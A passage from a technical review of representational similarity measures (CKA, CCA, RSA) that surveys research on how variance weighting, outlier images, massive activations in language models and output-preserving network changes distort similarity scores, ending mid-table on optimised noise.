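The readout result of Harvey and colleagues gives a more principled version of this defence, because it penalizes large readout weights. A direction with a tenth of another's spread needs weights ten times as large to produce the same output, so the penalty limits how much a readout uses it. Under this penalty, a readout multiplies the part of its target along each component by that component's variance. If the penalty applies to the size of the readout's output instead, all components count equally and the result is CCA.

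Whether CKA's weighting is reasonable depends partly on whether large weights are a problem. They may be a problem for a new readout that has to learn from limited or noisy data. But in a trained network, the next layer already has its weights, and these can be large on a small direction. The stretched example is the reverse case, with small weights on a large direction.

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested whether variance reflects importance. They trained small networks to report two independent facts about a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy fact was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each fact had its own output, and the networks reported both perfectly on inputs they hadn't seen, so in this sense the two were equally important.

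*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the layer before the output, an easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and a hard one only about 5%. If each feature lay along a single component, the hard one would have about a hundredth of the easy one's weight in CKA.

Two further checks in the 2024 experiments make it hard to dismiss the small direction as unimportant:

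- When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two principal components, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly, but it was at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four.
- Shifting the representations along the hard feature's direction flipped the network's answers about that feature without changing its answers about the easy one, unless the shift was extremely large. It also took a smaller shift than the easy feature needed, so the output was more sensitive to movement along the direction with less variance.

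They then compared many such networks with RSA, using Euclidean distances, which also depend on variance. Networks trained on hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy ones. In the 2025 paper, a network that computed both kinds of feature looked very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. These experiments didn't use CKA, but CKA weights large components even more strongly, so there is little reason to expect it to do better.

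The 2025 paper acknowledges that the high similarity was real, because the two networks shared the easy computation. But it would be wrong to conclude that they computed the same things overall.

The inequality had several causes. Networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to get more variance. Training the hard feature first narrowed the gap. Networks can also represent a nonlinear feature in more ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. Features that were rare in the training data got less variance too, even though the networks learned them just as well.

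The bias towards easy features isn't universal. In one set of image experiments, a ResNet, a common type of network, gave most variance to shape, although shape was the hardest feature to learn and colour the easiest. If anything, this weakens the defence of CKA, because a feature's variance then depends on the network's design and the details of training as well as on the feature's difficulty.

A direction with high variance can also be irrelevant to the task. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) examined three image encoders, DINOv2, SimDINOv2 and iBOT, in a simulated maze. Their first principal component had high variance and was correlated with task-irrelevant backgrounds and distracting objects. The paper notes that this may not be true of every encoder or environment. Where it is true, two encoders could get a high CKA score because they both respond to the background.

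Giving every direction equal weight can also be misleading. Lampinen and colleagues point out that their simple network has only two outputs, so all but two dimensions of its last hidden layer must be irrelevant to its behaviour. A measure that ignored variance would give each irrelevant dimension as much weight as each of the two that matter. Similar overweighting probably explains why PWCCA measured such large differences between BERT models that differed only in their random seeds. Ding and colleagues suggest that random starting weights add noise mainly to unimportant components, and that CCA methods may give these components too much weight.

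## Do trained networks contain such outliers without anyone adding them?

Yes, many large networks develop outliers in ordinary training. In some image classifiers, a small group of images produces much larger activations than the rest. In many language models, a few neurons take enormous values at a few positions in the text. Either kind of outlier can largely determine a CKA score.

### Blocks in large image classifiers

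The first sign of such outliers came from CKA maps, which show the CKA between every pair of layers. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) drew these maps for ResNets of many depths and widths, mostly trained on CIFAR-10. The maps of small networks looked like a checkerboard. The maps of wide or deep networks had a large bright square, which meant that many consecutive layers had nearly identical representations. This pattern, which they called block structure, appeared in every training run of a large network they examined, although its size and position varied.

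Blocks seem to arise when a network is large relative to its training set, rather than at a particular absolute size. When the researchers reduced the training data without changing the design, narrower networks developed blocks too.

The layers inside a block shared a first principal component that held a large share of the variance. Removing this component made the block almost disappear from the map. Every large network had a block, but the blocks of two networks that differed only in their random starting weights were highly dissimilar. Layers outside the blocks still resembled each other across networks.

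### The images behind the blocks

In their 2022 paper, Nguyen and colleagues explained this by checking where each test image fell along the first component. Most images had small values, but a few, which they call dominant datapoints, had values orders of magnitude above the median. These images all had blue backgrounds in one ResNet-164, a network 164 layers deep, and white backgrounds in another with a different random seed. In networks trained on tissue scans, the shared feature could be a clear pink background or large dark spots. Networks without blocks had no such group.

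To test whether these images caused the blocks, the researchers recomputed the maps without them, leaving the networks unchanged. Removing the 10% most dominant images eliminated the block in all three ResNet-164 runs they examined, and in one run removing 1% was enough.

They also tested whether background colour was responsible by filling each image with the colour of its top left pixel. In the network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds, solid blue images produced even larger activations than the original photographs, while solid white ones produced much smaller activations. The network whose dominant images had white backgrounds showed the opposite pattern. Solid green images had little effect on either network.

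This resembles the single-outlier theorem, except that here the outliers are in both layers being compared, so they can raise the score as well as lower it. To simplify, suppose the first component only marks the dominant images and holds nearly all the variance. Two layers of one network mark the same images, so their CKA is close to 1. If a second network marks a different 10% of the images, with no overlap, the correlation between the two sets of marks is −0.1/0.9, or about −0.11, and the CKA between the networks is roughly the square of that, 0.01. Both scores would stay almost the same whatever the layers did with the other images.

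Switching to another kernel doesn't solve the problem. Nguyen and colleagues tried a cosine kernel, which ignores the size of each image's activations, and RBF kernels with six bandwidths. The linear kernel gave particularly strong blocks, but all the kernels were sensitive to the dominant images. Removing those images eliminated the blocks whenever they appeared.

### Training without blocks

Two changes to training confirmed the explanation. The first randomly altered the colours of the training images, which reduced the blocks, as we would expect if background colour caused them. The second added a penalty to the training objective whenever a layer's first component held more than 20% of the variance. This eliminated the blocks without reducing accuracy.

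| Training data | Depth of network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 110 | 94.3% | 94.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 218 | 74.1% | 75.1% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | 56 | 77.8% | 79.2% |

So the networks did not need a dominant component to classify well. Nguyen and colleagues interpret the small gains cautiously, because changing the training to remove the blocks may also affect accuracy in other ways.

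The blocks also form early in training. In one 110-layer network, the first component began to hold most of the variance after about 30 training steps, and the map changed little after the 20th pass through the data. But the images that produced the block kept changing until much later, so two maps from the same training run can look alike even though different images produce their blocks.

### Were the blocks an artefact?

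There is good evidence that the blocks are partly real. The solid-colour test shows that the large component responds to a real property of the images. In the 2020 paper, Nguyen and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on each layer and found that accuracy hardly improved inside a block. They could delete parts of the network's middle stage with little loss of accuracy, but not in networks without blocks. Both of these tests, which do not use CKA, suggest that the layers in a block add little to the classification.

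But the CKA scores made the layers look more similar than they were. A score close to 1 suggests that two layers represent the whole test set in nearly the same way. If leaving out a tenth of the images removes the block, the layers can't have been that similar on the other nine tenths. Each layer in a block also applied a nonlinear transformation, and its ReLU units were inactive about as often as those elsewhere in the network.

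The dominant component probably also made the similarity scores between networks too low. Networks trained from different random seeds scored as more similar to each other when they were trained with the penalty. But the penalty may have made the networks learn more similar features, so this evidence is weaker than the result of removing the images.

The experiments used large networks and fairly small image collections, and Nguyen and colleagues left language models to later research.

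### Rogue dimensions in language models

Linguists had already found a similar problem in language models with a different measure. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, studied cosine similarity, which researchers often use to compare the representations of two words within one model. For representations u and v, it is

cos(u, v) = Σ_i u_i v_i / (||u|| ||v||)

Each term in the sum is the contribution of one neuron. Timkey and van Schijndel averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens (words or pieces of words) from Wikipedia. The four models they tested have 768 neurons per layer, so each neuron would contribute about 0.13% of the total if all contributed equally. In two late layers of XLNet, a model from 2019, a single neuron contributed 99% or more. Timkey and van Schijndel call such neurons "rogue dimensions".

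A neuron with a large but constant value would raise the cosine similarity of every pair without affecting which pairs look most alike. They therefore removed the neurons that contributed most to cosine similarity and checked how well similarities computed from the remaining neurons predicted the original ones. The table gives the share of variance explained (r²).

| Model and layer | One neuron removed | Three neurons removed |
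|---|---|---|
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Word2vec | 1.00 | 0.99 |

In XLNet and BERT, removing one of 768 neurons almost completely changed which pairs of tokens looked similar. Word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed representation, did not have this problem.

These results don't carry over to CKA automatically, because CKA centres the activations first. One rogue neuron in XLNet's last layer had an average activation of 180, while the others averaged close to zero. Centring removes that offset but not the neuron's variance. When Timkey and van Schijndel subtracted the averages, one to three neurons still drove the differences in cosine similarity in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet. They reached similar conclusions with Euclidean distance, which a constant offset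 does not affect. CKA gives even more weight to directions with high variance, so it should have the same weakness in these layers.

They then measured how much each neuron mattered to the models' predictions by setting it to zero in one of the last four layers and checking how the predicted words changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the neurons that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. In BERT, the mismatch between these neurons' influence on similarity and on predictions was smaller. Removing a rogue neuron often had more effect than removing an ordinary one, but not in proportion to its share of the similarity score. Many rogue neurons responded mainly to full stops or to the first position in the text.

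### Massive activations in newer models

Newer models have the same problem, often in a more extreme form. Researchers now usually speak of massive activations, which are huge values in a few neurons at a few token positions. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) compared language models from BERT to the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest activations reached about 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in the Llama model. A single principal component explained at least 90% of the variance in the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the first layer needed 835 components and the last needed 452.

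Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the first component's share of the variance directly, also in middle layers.

| Model | Components needed for 90% of variance (Li and Subramani) | Share of first component (Delisle and Tan) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | 99.9% |
| GPT-2 (small) | 1 | 97% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1 | 96% |
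| Llama-3.1-8B | 2,051 | 97% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 794 | 78% |

The two columns probably differ for Llama because the studies sampled different tokens. Delisle and Tan included every position, while Li and Subramani recorded only nouns, verbs and adjectives. In Llama, the massive activations occur mainly at a special token that marks the beginning of the text. When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, the first component's share fell from 97% to 3%. Two researchers could therefore get very different CKA scores for the same Llama layers if only one of them includes that token.

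Linear CKA weights components by their squared variance, so a component with 97% of the variance makes up more than 99.9% of the sum of squared variances. Even a component with 70% of the variance, which Delisle and Tan found in Gemma-2-9B, makes up at least 84% of that sum. If the component mainly separates the first token from all the others, two models that both make this separation will get a high CKA score regardless of how they represent the rest of the text.

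In the middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small classifier identified which of eight grammatical forms an English word had, such as plural or past tense, with about 96% accuracy. A single component could hardly separate eight forms that well, so most of this information is probably in the components that CKA almost ignores.

The problem also occurs outside language models, but not in every layer. The first component accounted for 96% of the variance in one layer of DINOv2, an image encoder. In Pythia-1.4B, it accounted for 93% to 94% in two earlier layers but 11% in the last layer.

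### A score of 0.99 between unequal models

Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) give an example of how such outliers affect CKA in *LastOPD*. They found a CKA of 0.99 between middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the larger Qwen3-4B. But the small model scored 24.5% on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, while the large one scored 82.9%.

The small model may represent the problems in much the same way and be worse at solving them, so the difference in ability does not by itself prove that the score is wrong. But Yang and colleagues found in the activations that a few massive dimensions dominated CKA. In the original map, the middle layers averaged 0.98 with little contrast between different pairs, so the score was little help in telling which layers corresponded. After they removed these dimensions, the best matches moved closer to layers at the same relative depth. The match between the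 last layers remained weak, at 0.38.

They also tested whether these dimensions were useless by training the small model to imitate the large one's internal states, with and without the massive dimensions in the target. Leaving them out lowered the small model's final mathematics score from 11.3% to 5.6%. When they also trained the small model on the large one's predictions, leaving the dimensions out lowered the score from 55.6% to 45.3%. The dimensions that inflate CKA therefore seem to be useful, at least as a training target.

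This fits Delisle and Tan's account, in which early layers produce massive activations that create attention sinks, tokens that attract much of the model's attention whatever the text is about. The model depends on these sinks, even though they carry little information about how it represents individual words.

### Dropping the largest dimensions

Some researchers now remove the outliers before computing CKA. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how typing errors, swapped words and other corruptions change the activations in GPT-2's layers. For each layer, they ranked the neurons by variance on the clean text and removed the top five from both the clean and corrupted activations.

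This is a reasonable precaution, but it relies on several assumptions:

- **The outliers lie along individual neurons.** CKA ignores rotations, but this procedure doesn't. If a rotation spread one large direction evenly over 768 neurons, dropping five of them would remove less than 1% of its variance. Massive activations do sit in a few neurons, so the assumption is safer for language models than it would be in general.
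- **Five is enough, and not too many.** Timkey and van Schijndel tried removing the top seven principal components instead, and found that the result depended heavily on the number. In RoBERTa, removing only one gave better agreement with human judgements of word similarity. In the last layer of GPT-2, no number helped significantly.
- **The same neurons are outliers in both sets of activations.** If a typing error produces a massive activation in a new neuron, that neuron stays in and can decide the score.
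- **The dropped neurons don't matter to the question.** If a corruption affects the model mainly by disrupting an attention sink, CKA on the remaining neurons may miss it.

Timkey and van Schijndel had more success with standardisation, which divides each neuron's centred activations by their standard deviation. It needs no cutoff, and it improved agreement with human judgements in all but the early layers of BERT. However, like CCA, it can give too much weight to small variations that are mostly noise.

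Another option is to remove tokens instead of neurons, as Nguyen and colleagues did with images. A massive activation is a single entry in the activation matrix, so dropping either its row or its column removes it. Dropping the first token position works well for Llama, but in Qwen2.5-7B the first principal component still held 99.7% of the variance. A cutoff based on activation size may work better. In tests on Qwen models, Delisle and Tan removed tokens whose activations were at least 5, 10 or 20 times the median size, and each cutoff removed only about 0.8% of the tokens.

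Massive activations similarly distort the usual score for sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of learned features. One set of autoencoders explained 99.96% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component. For a released set of Qwen autoencoders, the error outside the first component was 92 to 220 times the reported error. Without the extreme tokens, the two errors were almost equal.

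Delisle and Tan removed the first component from the activations when they trained their own autoencoders. They added it back before passing the result to the language model, because the model's attention sinks depend on it.

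## Can a network be given any similarity pattern while its outputs stay the same?

A network can be given a very wide range of similarity patterns, though not every one, while its outputs stay the same. Davari and colleagues retrained image classifiers to produce CKA maps they chose, including one shaped like a Christmas tree, and most of the classifiers lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. However, networks with the same accuracy can still give different outputs for individual inputs. The theory of simple networks provides stronger evidence, showing that hidden representations can change drastically while the output stays exactly the same for every input. It also shows that keeping the weights small removes much of this freedom.

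### Two losses and a moving weight

The method starts with a trained network and a target map, which gives the desired CKA for every pair of layers. Davari and colleagues continued training the network to minimise

L_distill + λ × L_map

The distillation loss, L_distill, grows as the network's outputs diverge from the original network's on the same images. The map loss, L_map, sums ln cosh(d) over the pairs of layers, where d is the difference between a pair's actual and desired CKA. For d between −1 and 1, ln cosh(d) is close to d²/2, so one large mismatch adds more to the loss than several small ones with the same total.

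The weight λ sets the balance between the outputs and the map. It started at 500 and changed at every step. If accuracy on a validation set had fallen too far below the original accuracy, the researchers multiplied λ by 0.8 to give the outputs more weight. Otherwise they divided it by 0.8 to give the map more weight. Ten steps in a row within the tolerance make λ about nine times as large, so the map's weight keeps growing until accuracy falls too far.

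The main network had nine layers and classified CIFAR-10 images. The original training took 200 passes through the data, and the retraining took 30. All the maps and accuracies below come from test images, which the network did not train on.

### What the retraining cost

| Network and measure | Original accuracy | CKA raised between first and last layers | CKA raised between all layers | CKA lowered between all layers |
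|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine layers, linear CKA | 85.9% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| Nine layers, RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.8 | 85.9% | 85.5% | 85.4% | 84.3% |
| Nine layers, RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.4 | 85.9% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| Nine layers, RBF CKA, bandwidth 0.2 | 85.9% | 85.6% | 85.4% | 85.3% |
| Vision transformer | 88.7% | 88.3% | 88.5% | 85.2% |

(Bandwidths are multiples of the median distance between representations.)

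Raising CKA never reduced performance by more than 0.6 points. Lowering CKA sometimes reduced it much more, by 4.2 points for one RBF bandwidth and 3.5 for the vision transformer. The larger drop in the transformer is probably because each block adds its result to its input and passes the sum on, so neighbouring blocks naturally have similar representations.

The researchers then used drawings of a Christmas tree, a goblin, a carrot, a bow and arrow, and a sword as targets. Accuracy stayed between 85.3% and 85.7%, and the maps resembled the drawings closely but not perfectly. Davari and colleagues attribute the mismatch to allowing only a small loss of accuracy, and report that allowing a larger loss gave a better match.

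Some drawings may also be impossible to match exactly, because the CKA values between layers constrain each other. The CKA between two layers is the cosine of the angle between their centred Gram matrices, with each matrix treated as one long vector. If layers 1 and 2 have a CKA of 0.9, and so do layers 2 and 3, then the CKA between layers 1 and 3 must be at least 0.62, so no network can match a drawing that shows a lower value there.

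Wide networks often have a large block of similar layers in their maps, which a few dominant images can produce. Davari and colleagues also trained ResNet-34 networks two, four and five times the normal width to match the map of a normal-width one. The blocks disappeared, and the maps became nearly identical to the target. Accuracy went from 93.9% to 93.3% at twice the normal width, from 93.7% to 94.1% at four times, and from 93.7% to 93.2% at five times. In a second family of networks, up to ten times the normal width, accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points.

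The ResNets also kept their new similarity maps on tissue scans, which look nothing like CIFAR-10 photographs. So the retraining had changed how the networks represent images in general, not just those in one dataset.

### One displaced group is enough

The map loss specifies which CKA values the network should have, but not how to reach them. To see what the optimisation had done, Davari and colleagues plotted the last hidden layer of the network in which they had raised CKA between all layers. Many points from a single class had moved far away from the rest. Positions along the first principal component ran from about −40 to 40 in the original network, but reached about 150 after the optimisation.

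This is a subset translation, which the researchers knew could lower CKA, but here it appeared in a network with raised CKA. It can do either because the score then depends almost entirely on whether two layers move the same images, as with the dominant images behind the blocks. For example, if each layer moves a tenth of the images and the two groups overlap by about 74%, CKA is about 0.5. By choosing the overlaps, one could in principle produce many different maps without moving the other images.

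The plot covers one layer of one network, so it doesn't show that every altered network works this way. But because the objective didn't include the translation, the plot is good evidence that gradient descent can easily change CKA by moving a group of points.

### Did the networks still do the same thing?

Based on their accuracies alone, the original network and the version with CKA raised between all layers could disagree on as many as 28.6% of the test images. The distillation loss makes such a large disagreement unlikely, but Davari and colleagues do not report how often the networks agreed.

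One variation replaced the distillation loss with the ordinary training loss, which compares the outputs with the correct labels. Accuracy was again between 85.4% and 85.6%. This version did not constrain the outputs to stay close to the original network's, so it shows only that equally accurate networks can have very different maps.

They also tested the altered networks on CIFAR-10 images with blur, fog, noise and other corruptions. The original network averaged 66.0% accuracy, and the three altered ones averaged 65.7%, 66.0% and 65.5%. This makes it less likely that retraining damaged the networks in a way that normal test images don't reveal, but networks with similar accuracies can still give different outputs on individual images.

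The results are therefore strong evidence that neither a network's CKA map nor its classification accuracy determines the other. Davari and colleagues also say that the high CKA between early and late layers contradicts previous findings, which seems too strong. Earlier researchers found low CKA between those layers in normally trained networks, and a network retrained to have high CKA doesn't refute this, though it does show that good accuracy doesn't require the usual pattern.

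### What close outputs leave open

A distillation loss constrains some parts of the output much more than others. It usually compares the probabilities that two networks assign to each class, computed after dividing each class's score by a number called the temperature. Davari and colleagues set the temperature to 0.2. Under the usual convention, this turns probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% into 99.8% for the first class and almost nothing for the others. The loss then depends mostly on whether the networks choose the same class, and hardly at all on how the original network ranked the remaining classes.

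In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied how much the last hidden layer can differ between models whose output distributions are close. They considered models that represent each input as a vector f(x) and each label as a vector g(y). The inner product of the two vectors is the label's score, or logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. Many classifiers and language models have this form.

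If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, and the vectors span the whole space (which requires more labels than dimensions), then their last-layer representations must be invertible linear maps of each other. Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly equal probabilities don't guarantee that the representations are even approximately related in this way.

They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities for each label, weights it by the first model's probability, and sums the results over all labels. Very unlikely labels therefore add little to the sum. If one model gives a label a probability of 0.0001 and the other gives it 0.000001, the logarithms differ by 4.6, but the label adds less than 0.0005 to the divergence.

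The counterexample works as follows in two dimensions:

1. Arrange the label vectors around a circle, and place the inputs of each class near the vector of their label.
2. Make a second model by shuffling the order of the labels around the circle, moving each class along with its label. Both models still pick the same label for every input, but the classes have different neighbours. For a suitable shuffle, no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.
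3. Lengthen all the label vectors. Both models become more certain of the label they pick, and the probabilities of the others shrink towards zero. The representations of the inputs don't change.

When Nielsen and colleagues increased the length from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the two representations stayed at or below 0.001. Invertible linear maps don't change this measure, so a stretch or rotation alone can't explain the low value.

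CIFAR-10 classifiers with a two-dimensional last layer showed something similar when trained from different random starting weights. In one network the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. The mean canonical correlation between the two was 0.55, although their test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18. But the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, which is not small, so the pair doesn't test the theorem about nearly equal outputs. It does show that equally good networks can have dissimilar representations. A two-dimensional layer is also unusually cramped, since each class can have only two neighbours on a circle.

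In the follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026), Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues tested distillation by training student networks to match a teacher's outputs, minimizing either KL divergence or the difference between logits.

| Task | Loss | Student accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 7 labels | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
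| Synthetic, 7 labels | Squared logit difference | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| CIFAR-100 | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | Squared logit difference | 49.3% | 0.76 |

The teachers had accuracies of 99.9% and 54.0%. In a third experiment, on bird images, a linear classifier did barely better than chance at identifying attributes such as crest colour from the KL students' representations. The students trained on logits kept much more of this information.

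Nielsen and colleagues also proved a guarantee for the logit version:

mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − d² / (mμ)

Here d² is the average squared distance between the two models' logits, m is the number of dimensions in the last layer, and μ is the smallest non-zero variance of one model's logits along a principal component. If the logits match closely enough, the last layers must therefore be nearly linear maps of each other.

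Davari and colleagues' experiment would be stronger if it matched logits instead of sharpened probabilities. But this would only partly constrain CKA, because CKA can change under a linear map. The guarantee also covers only the last hidden layer.

### Exactly equal outputs, different hidden layers

Braun and colleagues removed the uncertainty about outputs by studying a network simple enough to solve completely. It is the two-layer linear network from earlier, with output W2 W1 x. Inserting an invertible matrix Q after the first layer and its inverse before the second changes the hidden representation from W1 x to Q W1 x but leaves the output the same for every input.

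Such a Q can greatly change CKA. Davari and colleagues multiplied artificial representations by random invertible matrices and found that CKA dropped to zero even when the matrix entries had a small mean and a small spread. For points spread evenly over 1,000 dimensions, CKA should be about 0.71 if the entries average zero, but only about 0.06 if their average equals their standard deviation. A non-zero average stretches one direction far more than the others, and that direction then dominates the score.

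Q doesn't account for all the freedom, because many tasks don't use everything in the input. Braun and colleagues divide the input directions into three groups: those that matter for the task, those that vary in the data but don't matter, and those that never vary in the data. If H holds the hidden activations, with one column per input, then every network that fits the training data as well as possible has

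H = Q√S V^T X + Γ P X

X holds the inputs, again one per column. V^T picks out the input directions that matter for the task, and S holds how strongly the task depends on each. Q can be any matrix that keeps these directions distinguishable. P picks out the directions that vary but don't matter, and Γ puts them into the hidden layer in almost any way, as long as the second layer can still cancel them. A network that classifies animals could therefore use most of its hidden layer to represent background colour and still classify every animal correctly.

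To show how far this goes, they made the hidden activations draw an elephant. The network learned facts about 16 items, such as whether a pea is a plant, and had 16 hidden neurons. The table of activations thus had 16 rows and 16 columns, which one can display as a small picture with one pixel per activation. The construction has three steps:

1. Choose the picture, and solve for first-layer weights that turn each item's input into the matching column. The inputs were random vectors of 16 numbers. Such vectors are almost always linearly independent, so the first layer can send each item anywhere.
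2. Solve for second-layer weights that turn each column of the picture into the correct facts about that item. This is possible as long as the picture preserves the distinctions that the facts depend on.
3. Adjust both layers by gradient descent to remove the remaining error.

Neither the picture nor the similarities between its columns have anything to do with peas or plants. A researcher who looked for the hierarchy of animals, plants and objects in this Gram matrix would not find it, even though the network had learned the hierarchy perfectly.

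### The same representation for different functions

Building networks with the same first layer but different outputs is easier, because only the second layer has to differ. If the first layer encodes both whether an item is alive and whether it is heavy, one network could output whether it is alive and another whether it is heavy.

Braun and colleagues checked how often a similarity score would reveal whether two networks compute the same function. They let networks drift at random through the set of perfect solutions to a small regression task, then compared hidden layers from networks with the same function and with different functions. Linear regression from one hidden layer to another gave only slightly higher scores when the functions were the same. The scores depended mostly on how much irrelevant information the layers contained. A layer that also contains irrelevant information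 can predict one that doesn't, whether or not the networks compute the same function, but the reverse prediction works badly.

RSA fluctuated unpredictably when one of the networks was free to drift in this way, even when both networks computed the same function throughout. The task had only four training inputs and two outputs, so the sizes of these effects don't carry over to real networks. But their causes follow from the algebra and don't depend on the size of the task.

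### Why small weights remove much of the freedom

The elephant requires a rather strange network. Braun and colleagues show what happens when the solution must also satisfy a further condition.

| Solution type | What it minimises besides training error | Gram matrix of hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| General | nothing | almost free |
| Least-squares | size of the combined map, ‖W2 W1‖² | almost free |
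| Minimum representation norm | ‖W1 X‖² + ‖W2‖² | fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight norm | ‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖² | fixed by the training data |

Within each of the last two types, the hidden layers of two networks that learned from the same data can differ only by rotations and reflections. CKA ignores these, so the two networks would have a CKA of exactly 1.

For example, suppose a network has one hidden neuron and its two weights must multiply to 1. If both weights are 1, their squares add up to 2. Weights of 3 and 1/3 give the same output, but their squares add up to about 9.1. Making one layer larger and the other smaller therefore increases the sum of squared weights, as does storing irrelevant information.

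Braun and colleagues calculated the expected error when random noise disturbs the network. Noise in the inputs adds an error proportional to ‖W2 W1‖². This depends only on the combined map W2 W1, in which any Q still cancels, so requiring robustness to input noise barely constrains the hidden layer. Requiring accuracy on new data also barely constrains it, because networks with the same combined map give the same output for every input.

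Noise in the weights is different because an error in the second layer's weights gets multiplied by the hidden activations, and an error in the first layer's weights gets multiplied by the second layer's weights. With suitably scaled noise, the added error is proportional to ‖W1 X‖² + ‖W2‖², up to a constant. The networks that tolerate this noise best are exactly those with minimum representation norm. If brains or training procedures favour robustness to such noise, separate systems could end up with similar representations for that reason, and not simply because they perform the same task.

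Even among these solutions, neither the function nor the Gram matrix fully determines the other. The two minimum-norm types generally have different Gram matrices, so two networks that compute the same function can still get an imperfect similarity score if they are of different types. Networks with the same Gram matrix can also compute different functions. If we swap the labels "cat" and "dog" throughout the training data, the formulas of Braun and colleagues give the same Gram matrix, although the network now labels cats as dogs and dogs as cats.

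### Does this carry over to nonlinear networks?

Nobody has a complete description of the solutions for general nonlinear networks, so the evidence comes from particular changes that preserve the output. Braun and colleagues added noise to the weights of their digit classifiers with rescaled, duplicated or unused neurons. All three kinds of altered network deteriorated faster than the originals, which the researchers had trained from small random weights. Networks with duplicated neurons deteriorated less than the other two kinds because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. These results agree with the linear theory, but they cover only three ways of changing a network.

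For networks with one hidden layer, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that a broad class of output-preserving changes alters the hidden layer only by adding, duplicating or scaling neurons, or by reversing these operations. The Gram matrix is a sum of tables, one for each neuron, so duplicating a neuron adds its table again and scaling a neuron by 3 multiplies its table by 9. Adding a neuron adds a new table, even if no later layer uses that neuron.

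Theiss and colleagues demonstrated this with XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Gradient descent found six different ReLU networks with two neurons each, which formed two families that solve the task with different functions. The Gram matrices of the two families were nearly uncorrelated. They then took a network from one family, added a neuron with no outgoing weight, and duplicated and rescaled it. The Gram matrix moved towards that of the other family, while the network's function stayed exactly the same. They also constructed pairs of larger networks with identical functions and nearly uncorrelated Gram matrices.

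As in the linear case, choosing the smallest weights makes the Gram matrix unique under certain conditions. Each feature then affects the matrix in proportion to its contribution to the output.

*Contravariance Theory* gives a stronger argument that networks must have matching representations. It considers networks that have no redundant neurons and solve a task hard enough to require all of them. If the last layers of two such networks are linear maps of each other, the neurons in their earlier layers must match one to one, apart from rescaling, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights.

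This result limits which features two networks can have, but it does not guarantee a high CKA. The theorem allows rescaled neurons, and real networks may also contain duplicate and unused neurons. The paper shows that these irrelevant differences can completely dominate an RSA comparison, and it reports analogous results for linear CKA. It does not settle whether real networks are minimal enough for the theorem to apply.

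### How much freedom ordinary training leaves

Ordinary training probably doesn't produce representations like the elephant. Many training procedures include weight decay, which penalises large weights and so, in the linear theory, pushes towards the solution with the smallest weight norm. Gradient descent from small starting weights also tends to find task-specific representations. Network size may help too. In synthetic tests with two-dimensional representations, Nielsen and colleagues found that networks with wider hidden layers had closer output distributions and more similar representations on average, with less variation between pairs.

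But training doesn't remove all of this freedom. Plain gradient descent produced the two families of XOR networks, though no one was trying to make them different. The massive activations in language models are also hard to reconcile with a minimum representation norm, unless the models need them to compute their outputs, as they seem to for attention sinks.

Weight decay doesn't protect against deliberate manipulation either. Davari and colleagues trained the original nine-layer network with weight decay and kept similar settings when they retrained it towards the chosen maps. The penalty was evidently too weak to stop the map loss from pulling part of a class away from all the other images.

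## Can optimised noise score as highly as a real match?

Optimised noise can score close to 1 on every measure in wide use. This is unsurprising, because an optimiser can eventually turn noise into a copy of its target. In work presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, Cloos and colleagues used recordings of monkey neurons to test how much of the target the noise has to contain before its score looks convincing. For some measures, it had to contain surprisingly little.

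### From random numbers to a high score

The target X is a recording with one row for each experimental condition or trial. If the recording has several time steps, X has a row for each step of each condition or trial. The synthetic dataset Y starts as Gaussian noise of the same shape, and an optimiser adjusts it until its similarity score with X reaches a threshold near 1. The optimisation is guided only by the score, with no network or task involved in producing Y.

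During the optimisation, the researchers trained linear decoders to read a task variable from Y and tested them on held-out examples. If Y really resembled the recording, a decoder should have read the variable about as accurately from Y as from the real neurons.

| Recording | Brain area | Rows × columns | What the decoder reads | R² of pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
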